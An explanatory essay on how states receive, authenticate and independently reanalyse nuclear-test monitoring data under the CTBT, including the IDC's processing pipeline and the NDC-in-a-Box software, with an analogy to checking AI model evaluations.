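# How states reanalyse nuclear-test monitoring data for themselves, and whether AI model tests could be checked the same way

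## Who measures, who analyses and who judges under the test-ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions, military or civilian, of any size and in any place. The United Nations General Assembly adopted it on 10 September 1996, and states began to sign it two weeks later. To detect violations, the signatory states pay for a worldwide network of sensors and for an organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, which collects and analyses what the sensors record. The CTBTO sends its member states its findings and the recordings behind them, so a government that doubts a finding can have its own scientists reanalyse the recordings.

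An international body that tested artificial intelligence (AI) models for dangerous abilities and reported the results to governments would face similar doubts. Whether its member states could settle those doubts in the same way depends on what states can check under the test-ban treaty, which depends on who does each part of the work.

### A working system for a treaty not yet in force

The treaty will enter into force 180 days after the 44 states listed in its Annex 2 have all ratified it. These states took part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva, and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. Nine of these ratifications are missing. According to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified; India,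 Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Support elsewhere is close to universal. Tonga became the 179th state to ratify on 7 July 2026, according to CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* (2026), and CTBTO counts 188 signatories.

Until the missing states ratify the treaty, the CTBTO legally exists only as a Preparatory Commission of all the signatories, with a Provisional Technical Secretariat to do the work. The CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) gives a staff of 340 from 92 countries and a budget of about 139 million US dollars for 2025. The secretariat already runs the sensor network and the data centre, and gives signatories the access to data that the treaty promises to full parties. It cannot yet inspect a suspected test site, but it can rehearse an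 inspection. Robert Floyd, its executive secretary, described one such rehearsal in Namibia, with about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, to Elena Chernenko of the Russian daily Kommersant in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*.

### Who measures

The sensor network, the International Monitoring System (IMS), uses four technologies. Seismic stations record waves in the ground, hydroacoustic stations record sound waves in the oceans, and infrasound stations record sound waves in the air that are too low for people to hear. Radionuclide stations sample the air for the radioactive particles and gases that a nuclear explosion releases. The treaty's Protocol sets the number of stations of each type, and CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the number that, on 31 December 2025, were certified as meeting all technical requirements.

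| Station type | Planned | Certified at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic (sends data continuously) | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic (sends data on request) | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | 80 | 73 |
| All stations | 321 | 293 |

Sixteen laboratories, 14 of them certified, analyse samples from the radionuclide stations. Certified stations do not always deliver all their data. In 2024, average data availability was about 88% for the primary seismic stations and 84% for the auxiliary ones, according to the secretariat's CTBTO background document.

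Under Article IV of the treaty, as printed in CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022), the secretariat has authority over the IMS, but the states that host the stations own and operate them. So the state that runs a station may be one that others suspect of testing. Russia hosts 32 of the 337 stations and laboratories, and Floyd told Chernenko that it still operates its stations and sends their data to Vienna, three years after it revoked its ratification. Two things limit the damage a dishonest host could do. Digital signatures make it possible to detect tampering with data in transit, and a sizeable explosion shakes the ground in many countries at once, so stations elsewhere would still record it if one host withheld its data.

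Each monitoring technology also provides only part of the evidence. Wave data show where and when an event happened, how strong it was, and often whether it was an explosion. They cannot reliably show whether an explosion was nuclear, as CTBTO's *International Data Centre* explains. Radioactive particles or gas can show that, but they do not show where they came from, and the wind may take days or weeks to carry them to a station. Analysts then use weather data to calculate the air's path and compare it with the locations that the wave data suggest.

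### One signal on its way to a government

When the ground shakes in north-east Asia, the waves may reach a primary seismic station such as the one at Wonju in South Korea. The station records the movement as a waveform, a trace of ground motion against time, and sends it to the International Data Centre (IDC), the part of the Vienna secretariat that stores and processes the whole network's data. CTBTO's *Waveform data processing and analysis* describes the next steps.

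A program first scans the Wonju trace by itself for anything that stands out from the background noise. When it finds a signal, it measures the arrival time, size and direction, and estimates the accuracy of each measurement. A second program then takes the detections from all stations and tries to work out which ones come from the same event. This is harder because the Earth typically produces more than 100 earthquakes a day that the network has to sort, and waves from one may reach a distant station just as waves from another reach a near one. Once several detections fit a common origin, the program estimates the event's location. It also uses the location to estimate the event's size, correcting for how signals weaken with distance.

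The IDC sends the results to states as three Standard Event Lists, all produced before any person has looked at the signal. SEL1 comes out within an hour of the recording and uses only primary seismic and hydroacoustic stations, because infrasound travels too slowly to have arrived. The system then requests data on the SEL1 events from selected auxiliary stations. It uses those data and the first infrasound signals to produce SEL2 within four hours. SEL3 adds the late arrivals and comes out within six hours. CTBTO elsewhere gives two, six and twelve hours for the same lists.

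Analysts then review every event in SEL3. The shock in north-east Asia may turn out to be two events that the software merged, part of one event that it split, or no event at all. The analysts remove events that are not real, attach to events the signals that the software left unassigned, correct locations and search the data for missed events. They publish the results as the Reviewed Event Bulletin. CTBTO says this currently takes four to six days. The IDC's own general description gives two days, which is the target for when the treaty is in force.

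The analysts' review changes the automatic event list a great deal. *25 Years of Seismic, Hydroacoustic, and Infrasound Data Analysis at the CTBTO*, by Qorbani, Wang and colleagues, counts 1,270,000 events in SEL3 between June 1999 and May 2023. The analysts' full list for those years has 945,000, and the Reviewed Event Bulletin, which includes only events that meet a fixed standard, has 760,000. That is about three reviewed events for every five automatic ones, and analysts added some of the reviewed events by hand. According to CTBTO, the signatories' technical working group approved NET-VISA in 2025 as the analysts' new starting point. This program uses Bayesian statistics to find the set of events that best accounts for the detections.

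The last step in Vienna is also automatic, with a screening program that checks the reviewed events for signs that they were natural. An earthquake near a station usually produces small P-waves (the fastest waves, which arrive first) and large S-waves, and an explosion usually does the reverse. A station in South Korea recorded this contrast between North Korea's nuclear test of 2006 and an earthquake in the same region four years earlier. Explosions also tend to produce strong waves through the Earth's interior relative to those along its surface. The simplest test is depth, because an event hundreds of kilometres down is too deep to be a bomb.

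Drawing on 25 years of statistics, Villagrán, Mialle and Graham expect the screening program to screen out about 32% of reviewed events. It does not consider another 35%, because their magnitude is below 3.5. For 19% the data are insufficient, and the remaining 14% are tested but not screened out. If that 14% share held for all 760,000 reviewed events, it would come to more than 100,000 events, while the world has seen fewer than a dozen nuclear tests in the past three decades. An event stays on the list because the program could not dismiss it, and nearly all such events have nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

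States receive the waveform, the lists and the bulletin from Vienna through secure accounts. In most states that use them, they go to a national data centre (NDC), typically the country's earthquake institute or radiation protection agency. The IDC provides these centres with training and a software package, NDC-in-a-Box, for receiving and analysing the data. A seismologist at the NDC may look at the Wonju waveform and advise a ministry, which decides the government's view.

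### Who judges

The IDC publishes the location, time and size of an event and how well it fits the screening criteria, but does not rule on whether the event was a nuclear test. Under paragraph 18 of Part I of the treaty's Protocol, the centre's products are "without prejudice to final judgements with regard to the nature of any event", and those judgements remain the responsibility of the states.

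Under paragraph 21 of the same part of CTBTO's treaty text, a state may give the IDC its own screening criteria, which the IDC must apply regularly and free of charge, but the output counts as that state's product. A state may also ask the IDC's experts to help it identify the source of a particular event. All parties can see the resulting analysis, but it still counts as the requesting state's product (paragraph 20). A state may have its own software installed in Vienna, on the same terms, to calculate values that the IDC does not calculate (paragraph 22). The drafters evidently wanted the centre's technical skill to help answer the political question without the answer counting as the centre's own.

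Under the treaty, a state that judges an event suspicious can ask the other state for an explanation, which is due within 48 hours, or request an on-site inspection. An inspection request may rely on IMS data, on what the treaty calls national technical means (satellites, seismic stations and other instruments that a state runs for itself), or on both. Each government judges the event for itself, but the Executive Council, a political body of 51 member states, decides whether to inspect. Inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force, so for now only the governments' own judgements have any practical effect.

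I think there are good reasons for this arrangement and one obvious cost.

The secretariat never has to accuse one of the states that fund it and host its stations, and no government has to accept another's verdict. But disputes can go unresolved. When a government and the data centre interpret the same data differently, as they did over an event of June 2020, no one in Vienna has the authority to say which interpretation is right. The treaty gives all parties an equal right of verification "irrespective of their technical and financial capabilities", but in practice a state without seismologists will have to rely on someone else's judgement.

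### Rerun, reanalysis and replication

A national data centre that wants to check a finding from Vienna can do three different things with the Wonju signal.

A rerun repeats the analysis on the same recorded data with the same method and settings. The state runs the Wonju waveform through the software that the IDC used and checks whether it detects the same arrival at the same time. If it does, the IDC got its result from these data with this software, and nobody altered the result. However, a flaw in the software will affect the rerun just as it affected the original analysis.

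A reanalysis uses the same data but changes the method, the settings or the analyst's judgement. Many seismic detectors compare the average strength of the signal over the last second or so with its average over a much longer period, and report an arrival when the ratio passes a threshold. If a faint arrival on the Wonju trace reaches a ratio of 3, a detector with a threshold of 2.5 will report it and one with a threshold of 3.5 will miss it. Neither threshold is simply wrong, because a lower one also lets in more noise. If several detectors and a careful analyst all find the arrival, the finding does not depend on one choice of method. It could still result from a faulty instrument at Wonju, which further analysis of the same trace is unlikely to reveal.

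Replication tests the finding with newly collected data, such as the record of a station that the state runs outside the IMS. The fastest seismic waves travel roughly eight kilometres a second at regional distances, so a station 800 kilometres from the location in the bulletin should record a signal about 100 seconds after the event. If it does, a broken or manipulated sensor at Wonju can no longer explain the finding. But the event will not happen again, so replication works only if another instrument was running at the time.

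The IDC's products allow different kinds of check. Programs alone produce the Standard Event Lists, so a state with the same software and settings could in principle rerun them, provided that it used only the data that had reached Vienna by the deadline. If it included late data, its SEL1 would differ from the original even if everyone had worked correctly. Nobody can rerun the Reviewed Event Bulletin in this sense, because it contains the decisions of particular analysts. A second team working through the same waveforms makes its own decisions, so it produces a reanalysis.

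### The parts of an AI evaluation

An AI evaluation tests what a model, a trained program that produces text or actions in response to its input, can do or tends to do. The testers write a set of tasks, such as finding the weak point in a small computer program and using it to read a hidden password. An evaluation harness is the software that gives the model these tasks, runs any tools the model uses, such as a command line or a web browser, records what it does and computes a score. Within the harness, the scorer decides whether an answer counts as a success. It may be a few lines of code that compare the answer with the real password, a person, or a second model that grades longer answers. The evaluation log is the full record of one test run, with the prompts, outputs, tool calls, settings and scores. It is the closest equivalent to a stored waveform, because anyone who has it can reanalyse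 the test by applying a different scorer to the same answers. A replication would need new evidence, for instance from tasks that the checking state wrote itself. A rerun also needs the harness and access to the model, because the model has to attempt the tasks again. The second set of answers will seldom match the first exactly, because with the usual settings the software chooses each piece of the output partly at random.

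## How a state receives the raw data

To reanalyse the Wonju signal, a national data centre needs the waveform itself as well as the measurements made in Vienna. It also needs a way to check that nobody altered the waveform between the sensor in South Korea and its own computers. A few paragraphs of the treaty cover access to the data, but the check depends on cryptography and partly on trust.

### What the treaty entitles a state to

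Article IV, paragraph 14, of CTBTO's treaty text requires the secretariat to store all data, "both raw and processed", and make them available to every state party. Paragraph 18 gives each state a right to all the data that reach the IDC. A state can use this right without hosting a station, suspecting anyone or giving a reason.

Paragraph 20 of Part I of the Protocol gives states two ways to get the data. A state can set up a standing order, and the IDC regularly forwards the products and recordings the state has chosen. The other way is to request specific data, such as ten minutes of the Wonju trace from last March, or to search the IDC's database directly.

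A state can also request data that the IDC in Vienna doesn't already hold. The auxiliary seismic stations send data only when the IDC asks for it, and the IDC asks for the minutes around events that its software has already found. A state that thinks the software missed something can have the IDC fetch other recordings from a station's own archive. Without this right, a state could reanalyse only the recordings that the IDC had chosen to collect from those stations. The state has to act quickly, because stations are required to keep their recordings for only seven days, according to *CTBTO* (Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues, 2012), a chapter written mostly by CTBTO staff for a seismology manual. After that, whether the recordings still exist depends on the host.

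Both services are free to the state that uses them. Members fund the system through annual contributions based on the United Nations scale of assessments, so the largest economies pay most. The organisation pays to send data to Vienna even from the auxiliary stations, whose hosts pay the running costs. A state pays only for extras, such as the transmission of data it wants in a dispute from a "cooperating national facility", a certified station outside the IMS. A member two full years behind with its contributions loses its vote under Article II, but that rule does not affect its access to data.

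The negotiators left the volumes and formats of the data to an operational manual, which the states parties cannot formally approve until the treaty enters into force.

### From the station to Vienna

A primary seismic station such as Wonju typically samples ground motion 40 or more times a second. It packs the samples into frames, each covering a few seconds, and sends them continuously to Vienna. Under the technical requirements given by Coyne and colleagues, Vienna should receive at least 98% of the expected data, and 97% within five minutes of recording.

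When a connection comes back after a failure, the station sends the newest data first and the backlog in between, so the live stream recovers at once. Frames in the current format have sequence numbers, so the receiver can see which are missing. A host that withholds data therefore leaves a visible gap, though it can claim that a power cut caused it.

The frames travel over the Global Communications Infrastructure, the CTBTO's own data network. In the basic arrangement, a small dish at the station sends them by satellite to a ground station, and a land line carries them from there to Vienna. Some countries instead collect the data from several stations at one domestic site and send them on together. The network had 215 satellite connections and six land lines when Coyne and colleagues described it, and it now also uses mobile and internet links.

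Auxiliary seismic stations and radionuclide stations send their data in pieces. Once the IDC has a preliminary location for an event, it requests data from all auxiliary seismic stations within 30 degrees of it, or roughly 3,300 kilometres, and from any others that probably recorded the event. The request names the station, the channels and the start and end times, and the waveform comes back by e-mail. Radionuclide stations work on a daily schedule because they have to collect air and measure the sample before sending anything. A station that samples particles sends one spectrum a day, and one that samples noble gases sends one or two.

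In 2025 the network carried an average of 36 gigabytes of data and products a day, according to CTBTO's annual report. A contractor runs it and has to keep it available 99.5% of the time. Availability in 2025 was 96.6%, slightly lower than the year before. The secretariat attributes most of the shortfall to long power cuts and maintenance at certain sites, and without those sites availability was 99.60%.

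The higher figure is a fair measure of the contractor's performance, but the lower one is closer to what a state experiences, because a station without electricity sends no data, whoever is at fault. At 96.6%, a link is down for an average of about 12 days a year.

The stations themselves probably lose more data than the network does. The primary seismic stations averaged about 88% in 2024, ten points below the requirement, and network failures of a few per cent cannot explain a gap that large. Much of the equipment is old. In 2025 the CTBTO worked on 62 projects to replace or rebuild equipment at certified stations, including Wonju.

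### From Vienna to a national data centre

A signatory gets its data through a Secure Signatory Account. CTBTO's *Secure Web Portal* explains that each state nominates the account's users on an official form, which its diplomatic mission or principal point of contact submits. The users are often staff of the national data centre, but a state can also nominate people at other institutes. Because the right to the data belongs to the state, a university seismologist cannot use the account unless her government nominates her.

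An authorised user can reach most of the CTBTO's online services with a single login. *IDC Software for NDCs, Status and Future* (Keda, Graham and Villagrán, 2025) lists the services for national data centres, four of which deliver recordings.

| Service | How a user gets the data | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Secure web portal | Searches for recordings, event lists and bulletins in a browser | Once the IDC has stored or published them |
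| Verification Data Messaging System | Sends a message in a standard format, as a single request or a standing order | On request, or as new material comes in |
| FDSN web service | Has a program fetch a chosen stretch of waveform, using a standard common in earthquake research | On request |
| SeedLink | Has a program keep a connection open, through which waveforms arrive continuously | Almost live |

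The portal is the easiest to use. A December 2025 release removed some earlier limits on data and improved its event map. The messaging system and the web service suit a data centre that wants its own programs to collect recordings every day.

SeedLink, which the CTBTO has offered since January 2021, is the fastest way to receive the data. The Wonju trace should reach Vienna within five minutes, and a state connected through SeedLink can have it soon afterwards. A national data centre can therefore search for and locate the event before the first automatic list, SEL1, appears, so Vienna's answer cannot influence its own. However, only stations that send data continuously can be followed almost live. Auxiliary stations send recordings only on request, and radiation spectra arrive once or twice a day at best.

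States are using the live stream much more than they did. Users retrieved an average of 600 gigabytes a month through SeedLink in 2024 and 1.8 terabytes a month by the end of 2025, according to CTBTO. The later figure is about 60 gigabytes a day, more than the whole communications network carries on average, so the two figures must cover different traffic. SeedLink presumably runs largely over the ordinary internet, and the IDC sends the same Wonju trace again to each centre that wants it.

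The growth is weak evidence of how many states are involved, since a few centres that each added many stations could account for it. Keda and colleagues also report that IDC staff handle about 1,000 technical requests a year from national data centres. For a small centre, this help may be as useful as the data stream.

### How a recipient can tell that the data are genuine

The Wonju trace passes through equipment belonging to South Korea, a network contractor and the CTBTO before another state sees it. Any of them might have a reason to change it, or a rival might suspect that they do. A digital signature protects against this.

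This kind of signature uses a pair of matching keys. The station keeps the private key secret and uses it to calculate a signature from each block of data. Anyone with the public key can then check the signature against the data. The check fails if even one sample has been changed on the way, and nobody without the private key can produce a signature that passes. In the current format for continuous data, the station signs the trace from each sensor separately and then signs the whole frame. The private key is in a tamper-resistant device, and the system reports any attempt to interfere with it.

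An older method uses one secret key for both signing and checking. This works for two partners who trust each other, but in a treaty with many members, every state that could check a recording could also forge one. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, a report from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, recommended using public keys for multilateral monitoring and authenticating the data at all critical stations.

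A recipient still has to know that a public key really belongs to Wonju. To solve this problem, Craft's *A key management concept for the CTBT International Monitoring System* proposes a system for generating and distributing keys that all parties could trust. The CTBTO now runs such a system.

At each station, a nominated operator generates a pair of keys, requests a certificate from the CTBTO and installs it. The certificate is a signed statement that the public key belongs to that station. Operators need some training because they have to install certificates on recording equipment from several manufacturers. CTBTO's *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations* announced a three-day course for them in April 2026. The IDC also signs its commands to a station to calibrate its seismometer, and the station checks the signature before carrying out the command.

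A valid signature shows that the data have not changed since the station signed them, but not that the sensor recorded what happened. A host that controls the site could move the seismometer or feed a false signal into the recorder, and the station would still sign the result. A signature on the log of an AI test would have the same limit.

Several measures make such a fraud harder. Seismic stations report whether anyone has opened the instrument vault and whether the clock is synchronised. Paragraph 4 of Part I of the Protocol allows the secretariat to enter a station to check its equipment. *Putting the CTBT into practice* also points to the overlap between stations, which helps against falsified records as well as withheld ones.

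A state may also distrust the secretariat in Vienna. The secretariat cannot alter a signed trace without the station's private key, but it issues the certificates, so someone there could in principle certify a false key. A state that suspected this could ask South Korea for its copy of the Wonju recording and compare it with the secretariat's. The fraud would then succeed only if both the secretariat and South Korea took part.

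The protection also depends on the format in which a state requests its data. Coyne and colleagues describe three formats for sending a waveform in a message, and only one includes the signatures. The other two deliver plain or compressed numbers, which anyone could have edited. SeedLink, a live-streaming protocol from earthquake research, has no field for the signatures in its standard packets. A data centre that notices something on the live stream, and may have to defend its interpretation in a dispute, should probably also request the signed data for the same period.

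### What scientists get

Researchers without a government nomination can apply to the virtual Data Exploitation Centre (vDEC), which has given scientists access to the CTBTO's archive since 2011. Access is for research connected with the monitoring system, or for other purposes named in the contract. CTBTO's *For Researchers and Experts* gives two examples, tracking whale sounds and using machine learning to improve event detection.

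The contract is free but has strict terms. According to *The Hydroacoustic Network of the CTBT International Monitoring System* (2022), which reviews access to the underwater stations, a researcher may use the data only for the exact purpose stated in the application and may not share the raw recordings. Researchers also receive only archived data, so they cannot follow events as they happen. An authorised user from a signatory state can receive a live stream without proposing a project.

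At the end of 2025 there were 28 active vDEC contracts, with 60 users in 13 countries. These numbers are small for one of the largest collections of its kind, built up over about 30 years. Separate agreements with the CTBTO cover tsunami warning, and in 2025 Cuba and Peru became the 21st and 22nd states to sign one.

### Why the data are confidential, and what this costs

Article II, paragraph 7, of the treaty requires a state to treat as confidential the information and data that it receives "in confidence" from the organisation, and to use them only in connection with its rights and duties under the treaty. Article IV makes each state responsible for using IMS data in accordance with that rule, and requires measures to protect information about civil and military activities revealed during verification. *The Hydroacoustic Network of the CTBT International Monitoring System* adds that the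 data belong to the state that hosts the station, so only that state can decide whether to make them public.

This is understandable, because sensors built to find nuclear explosions also record much else. Radionuclide stations can pick up releases from nuclear power plants and reprocessing plants, which a government or an operator may not want strangers to discuss. Hydrophones in the deep ocean can detect events at great distances, and in 2017 they recorded signals linked to the loss of the Argentine submarine *San Juan*. The network depends on 89 host states, and a state might refuse to host a station if it feared being embarrassed by what the station recorded.

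But some host countries have given up confidentiality. Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States have made the data from their hydroacoustic stations freely available since 2014, through a public archive for seismologists. *The Hydroacoustic Network* includes 13 lines of code that fetch and plot ten minutes of recordings from Wake Island in the Pacific, starting at the time of North Korea's nuclear test of 3 September 2017, about 4,300 kilometres away. The first seismic wave arrived after 7 minutes and 25 seconds and shows up on all six hydrophones. Anyone can run this code, or a program that watches the open stations for new signals almost as they arrive. Outsiders cannot do this with the closed hydrophone stations, and any of the three governments could end its public access at any time.

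The same review finds that most of the closed hydroacoustic stations have a public seismometer nearby that can partly replace them. At two of the closed sites, the public instruments are so near that their waveforms are probably almost identical to the confidential ones, so secrecy there seems to protect little. Only two of the eleven hydroacoustic stations, in Mexico and Portugal, have no public substitute.

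The restrictions may also make the monitoring worse. *CTBTO International Monitoring System Data for Science* (2018), a conference abstract that presents vDEC, argues that scientific work on the data improves the detection programs and helps to separate explosions from background noise, and that data quality improves when many scientists examine the recordings. This argument for vDEC applies more strongly to open data, because the contract, the fixed purpose and the delay all keep people away. The critics also have some support from Paragraph 10 of Article IV, under which nobody may read the treaty as restricting the international exchange of data for scientific purposes. That paragraph has not opened the closed stations, because the decision remains with their hosts.

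Confidentiality also limits who can check the recordings when a government disagrees with the IDC. Other signatories can examine them and judge for themselves, but journalists, and scientists without a nomination or a suitable contract, can do so only if the hosts of the relevant stations have opened their data. A government that wants to convince the public therefore has to rely on open stations or ask the hosts for permission to publish.

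## Running the data centre's processing at home: NDC-in-a-Box

A government that has received the Wonju waveform and checked its signature needs software to turn that long series of numbers into an event with a place, a time and a magnitude. To rerun the IDC's analysis, it needs the software that the IDC used. Paragraph 22 of Part I of the Protocol requires the IDC, where necessary, to help states develop the ability to receive, process and analyse IMS data at their own data centres. Besides training, the main help is NDC-in-a-Box, a suite of programs that the IDC develops with advice from national experts.

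### How the suite came about

The plan to share software is about as old as the IDC. Keda and colleagues trace it to two workshops in 1999. In Hannover, experts discussed how states could evaluate the verification system and concluded that states would need software to do so. In Vienna, they discussed giving states the IDC's own programs. But copyright restricted both the software the IDC used when it began operations in 2000 and the next version, which Keda and colleagues call the current one.

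The IDC's substitute was Geotool, a program for displaying and measuring seismic signals. American developers had written it in the early 1990s for ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and a US Air Force laboratory had improved it by 1995. The IDC proposed Geotool at a workshop in Edinburgh, apparently in 2001, and the states' experts accepted. Data centres in 30 states tried it, and regular releases of NDC-in-a-Box began around 2002.

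With Geotool, an analyst could open the Wonju trace, measure an arrival and locate an event by hand. But for more than a decade the suite had nothing comparable to the programs that produce the IDC's Standard Event Lists, so a state that relied on it could not rerun the automatic processing.

A project with the European Union, which began in 2013, filled this gap. Under the plan described in *An integrated data acquisition, processing and analysis platform for NDCs* (Miljanovic Tamarit, 2015), the CTBTO would add SeisComP, an open-source package that many earthquake centres already used for live monitoring, and the DTK tools, which specialise in infrasound. Ten national data centres volunteered to test early versions and tell the developers what they needed. According to *Combining IMS and non-IMS seismic stations using CTBTO distributed software (NDC-in-a-Box)* (Wang, Le Bras and colleagues,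 2021), SeisComP was integrated in 2016 and made automatic processing possible.

The project also gave the suite a database whose tables copy those of the IDC, as Miljanovic Tamarit explained in *Extended NDC-in-a-BOX (EU/CTBTO Joint Action V) data model* (2015). Because the columns match, a state can compare its detections with Vienna's line by line. The CTBTO has also distributed most of the programs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with the software already installed. This spares small centres a difficult installation and removes one source of accidental differences in results.

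The suite is still restricted to users whom a member state has designated for access to IMS data and IDC products, according to *The NDC-in-a-Box Waveform Data Processing Tools* by Poplavskiy, Perez and colleagues. Some of its parts, such as the standard version of SeisComP, are open to anyone. An outside seismologist can therefore analyse recordings from the open stations, but cannot legally use the complete suite to check the IDC's work on them.

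### What version 7.2 does with a signal

NDC-in-a-Box has three parts, for waveforms, radionuclides and atmospheric transport. The CTBTO released version 7.2 in February 2025, and its annual report, which runs to the end of that year, still lists version 7.3 as upcoming.

The waveform part begins with SeisComP, which collects the Wonju data as they arrive, stores them and processes them automatically. The CTBTO adds modules that the public version lacks, which convert data formats and locate events by the IDC's methods. The detector, scDFX, is a version of the IDC's detector, DFX, that runs inside SeisComP.

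States can group the detections into events with SeisComP's own program, Autoloc, or with NET-VISA, the Bayesian program that will give the IDC's analysts their new starting point. NET-VISA treats a detection as a possible P-wave and forms a trial event that could have caused it. It then reassigns detections between trial events and adjusts each event's location, depth, time and magnitude. It scores each trial event by comparing the probability that the event caused the detections with the probability that they are noise or the lingering tail of an earlier signal. A score of 20 means that the event is 20 times as probable as the alternative. NET-VISA discards events with a score below 1.

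An analyst can then open the result in Geotool, move an arrival time that the detector placed too late, remove a detection that belongs to another earthquake, and recalculate the location.

Infrasound needs a different method because wind produces so much noise. An infrasound station has several pressure sensors, often a kilometre or more apart. A sound wave from a distant explosion reaches each sensor with nearly the same shape but at slightly different times, while gusts of wind look different at each one. The program DTK-GPMCC searches for matching shapes and uses the delays to calculate the direction the sound came from. If two sensors are 1,000 metres apart and the wave travels at 340 metres a second, a delay of about 2.9 seconds means the wave moved along the line between them, and no delay means it crossed that line at right angles. A companion program, DTK-DIVA, helps the analyst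 look through the many detections this produces.

The suite includes iNSPIRE, which analysts use to review radionuclide spectra from air samples. A spectrum shows how much radiation the detector counted at each energy, and each radioactive substance produces peaks at its own energies. Barium-140, a product of nuclear fission, has a strong peak at 537 kiloelectronvolts. According to *iNtegrated Software Platform for the Interactive REview*, the IDC developed iNSPIRE to replace older programs such as Saint2 and Norfy with a single one, both in Vienna and in the national centres. Version 7.2 lets users load a spectrum file directly.

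WebGRAPE handles atmospheric transport, helping an analyst see which regions the air in a sample could have come from. It runs on the analyst's computer or online. Its data come from the IDC in Vienna, which uses weather data to calculate how sensitive each sample would be to a release at each place and time. A state that uses these files relies on the IDC's weather modelling, even if it draws its own conclusions. The CTBTO has updated WebGRAPE since the release of version 7.2. Keda and colleagues date the update to July 2025, while the annual report dates it to December.

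### One detection worked by hand

The detector compares the average size of the ground's movement, whether up or down, over a short window with the average over a longer window just before it. In an invented example for Wonju, the movement averages 35 units over the last second and 10 units over the 30 seconds before that, when there was only background noise. Dividing the first average by the second gives a ratio of 3.5.

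The detector reports an arrival when the threshold in its settings file is 3 and nothing when it is 4. The recording, the program and the other settings are the same in both cases.

The lengths and positions of the windows can also determine whether a detector catches the signal. If the short window covers two seconds, and the ground moved by only 10 units in the extra second, the short-window average falls to 22.5 and the ratio to 2.25, so the detector misses the signal even with the threshold of 3. If the 30-second long window includes the second with the signal, its average rises from 10 to about 10.8 and the ratio drops from 3.5 to about 3.2. A detector with a threshold of 3.3 would then miss the signal, but would catch it if the long window excluded that second.

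A lost detection can remove a whole event. Suppose only three stations, including Wonju, recorded the shock, and the program needs three detections to form an event. The IDC uses a threshold of 3 and lists the event. A national data centre with a threshold of 4 misses the Wonju signal, so it finds two detections and no event. Its government might conclude that the IDC had invented the event or that somebody had altered the data, although both centres had used the same software honestly. A state has to know that its settings matched the IDC's before it can draw any conclusion from a failed rerun.

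The CTBTO therefore sends out settings as well as programs, and Poplavskiy and colleagues report that it updates the settings every month so that national centres keep up with changes in the IDC's processing and in the network. A centre that has skipped a few updates may get different results from the IDC's for today's events. To rerun an event from last March, a centre needs that month's settings, so it has to keep old versions as well as install new ones.

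The version of SeisComP matters too. NDC-in-a-Box 7.2 contains SeisComP 6.6.3, and the two are numbered separately. gempa, the German company that develops SeisComP for the CTBTO, has since released newer public versions. *SeisComP released in version 7* (2025) describes changes to how the software measures amplitudes and calculates magnitudes, in a release that altered 4,640 files. *SeisComP released in version 7.4* (2026) lists an upgrade to LOCSAT, a program that calculates locations. A national centre with a public copy of SeisComP may have good reasons to install these improvements, but it should not expect its results to match those of the older version in the suite.

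### How closely the copy matches Vienna

In the abstract for a September 2025 talk, Villagran-Herrera of the CTBTO describes the suite as software that "can replicate the results of the IDC". The slides for the talk, which he wrote with his CTBTO colleagues Keda and Graham, are more cautious. They write that the suite includes the IDC's functions "in principle", and they list as an area for improvement that it "needs to (eventually) replicate" the results of the operational software. The slides are the better guide because they also list what is missing.

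A comparison by task shows how much of the IDC's processing a state could actually repeat in 2025.

| Task | NDC-in-a-Box 7.2 | IDC operations |
|---|---|---|
| Detect seismic signals | scDFX | DFX, the original |
| Group detections into events | NET-VISA or Autoloc | Global Association, an older program, for the standard lists; NET-VISA for a parallel list |
| Review seismic events by hand | Geotool | Analyst Review Station |
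| Analyse infrasound | DTK-GPMCC 7.4.1 | DTK-GPMCC 7.4.2 |
| Process radiation spectra automatically | Does not yet give the IDC's results | The IDC's own automatic system |
| Review radiation spectra by hand | iNSPIRE | The same version of iNSPIRE |

Only the software for reviewing spectra is identical to the IDC's. This is an improvement on the past, which the IDC made by developing one program, iNSPIRE, for both its own analysts and national centres. It delivered the first version to national centres in November 2020, about six months before its own analysts began to use it. But before an analyst in Vienna reviews a spectrum, software has already searched it for peaks and proposed which substances caused them. According to Keda and colleagues, the suite still needs a way to obtain these same automatic results. Until it has one, an analyst at a national centre may begin with a different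 list of peaks from an analyst in Vienna, even with the same program.

The detectors are closely related, but their measurements are not yet identical. Poplavskiy and colleagues say that work continues to bring the suite's amplitude measurements into line with the IDC's. The effect on magnitudes is usually small, because magnitude depends on the logarithm of the amplitude. A measurement that is 10% larger raises the magnitude by about 0.04. That could still matter near a limit. The screening program has a lower limit of 3.5, so it would skip an event if one calculation put it at 3.48 but consider it if the other put it at 3.52.

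Two runs of NET-VISA on identical detections may give slightly different results unless they use the same sequence of random numbers, because it improves its trial events partly by trying random changes to their location, depth, time and magnitude and keeping the best. It also uses the analysts' past decisions to estimate, for each station, how far arrival times and directions usually differ from the predictions. In the IDC's configuration around 2020, it updated these estimates every week from 60 days of analysts' results. The suite includes a training script, so a national centre can train its own copy, but a copy trained on other data would differ from the IDC's. According to CTBTO, the analysts' new starting point will use estimates from a longer period. These should change less often, which would make a rerun easier to arrange.

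Australia's national data centre has published the most direct test of whether the suite reproduces Vienna's results. Spiliopoulos and Nikolova (2021), in *Australian NDC testing of the NET-VISA application integrated with SeisComP3*, ran the suite on IMS data and found that it reproduced VSEL3, the automatic list that NET-VISA produces in Vienna, "to a satisfactory extent". This is good evidence that the suite works outside Vienna, but weaker evidence of an exact match, because "satisfactory" leaves room for differences, and a dispute may concern an event on which the lists differ.

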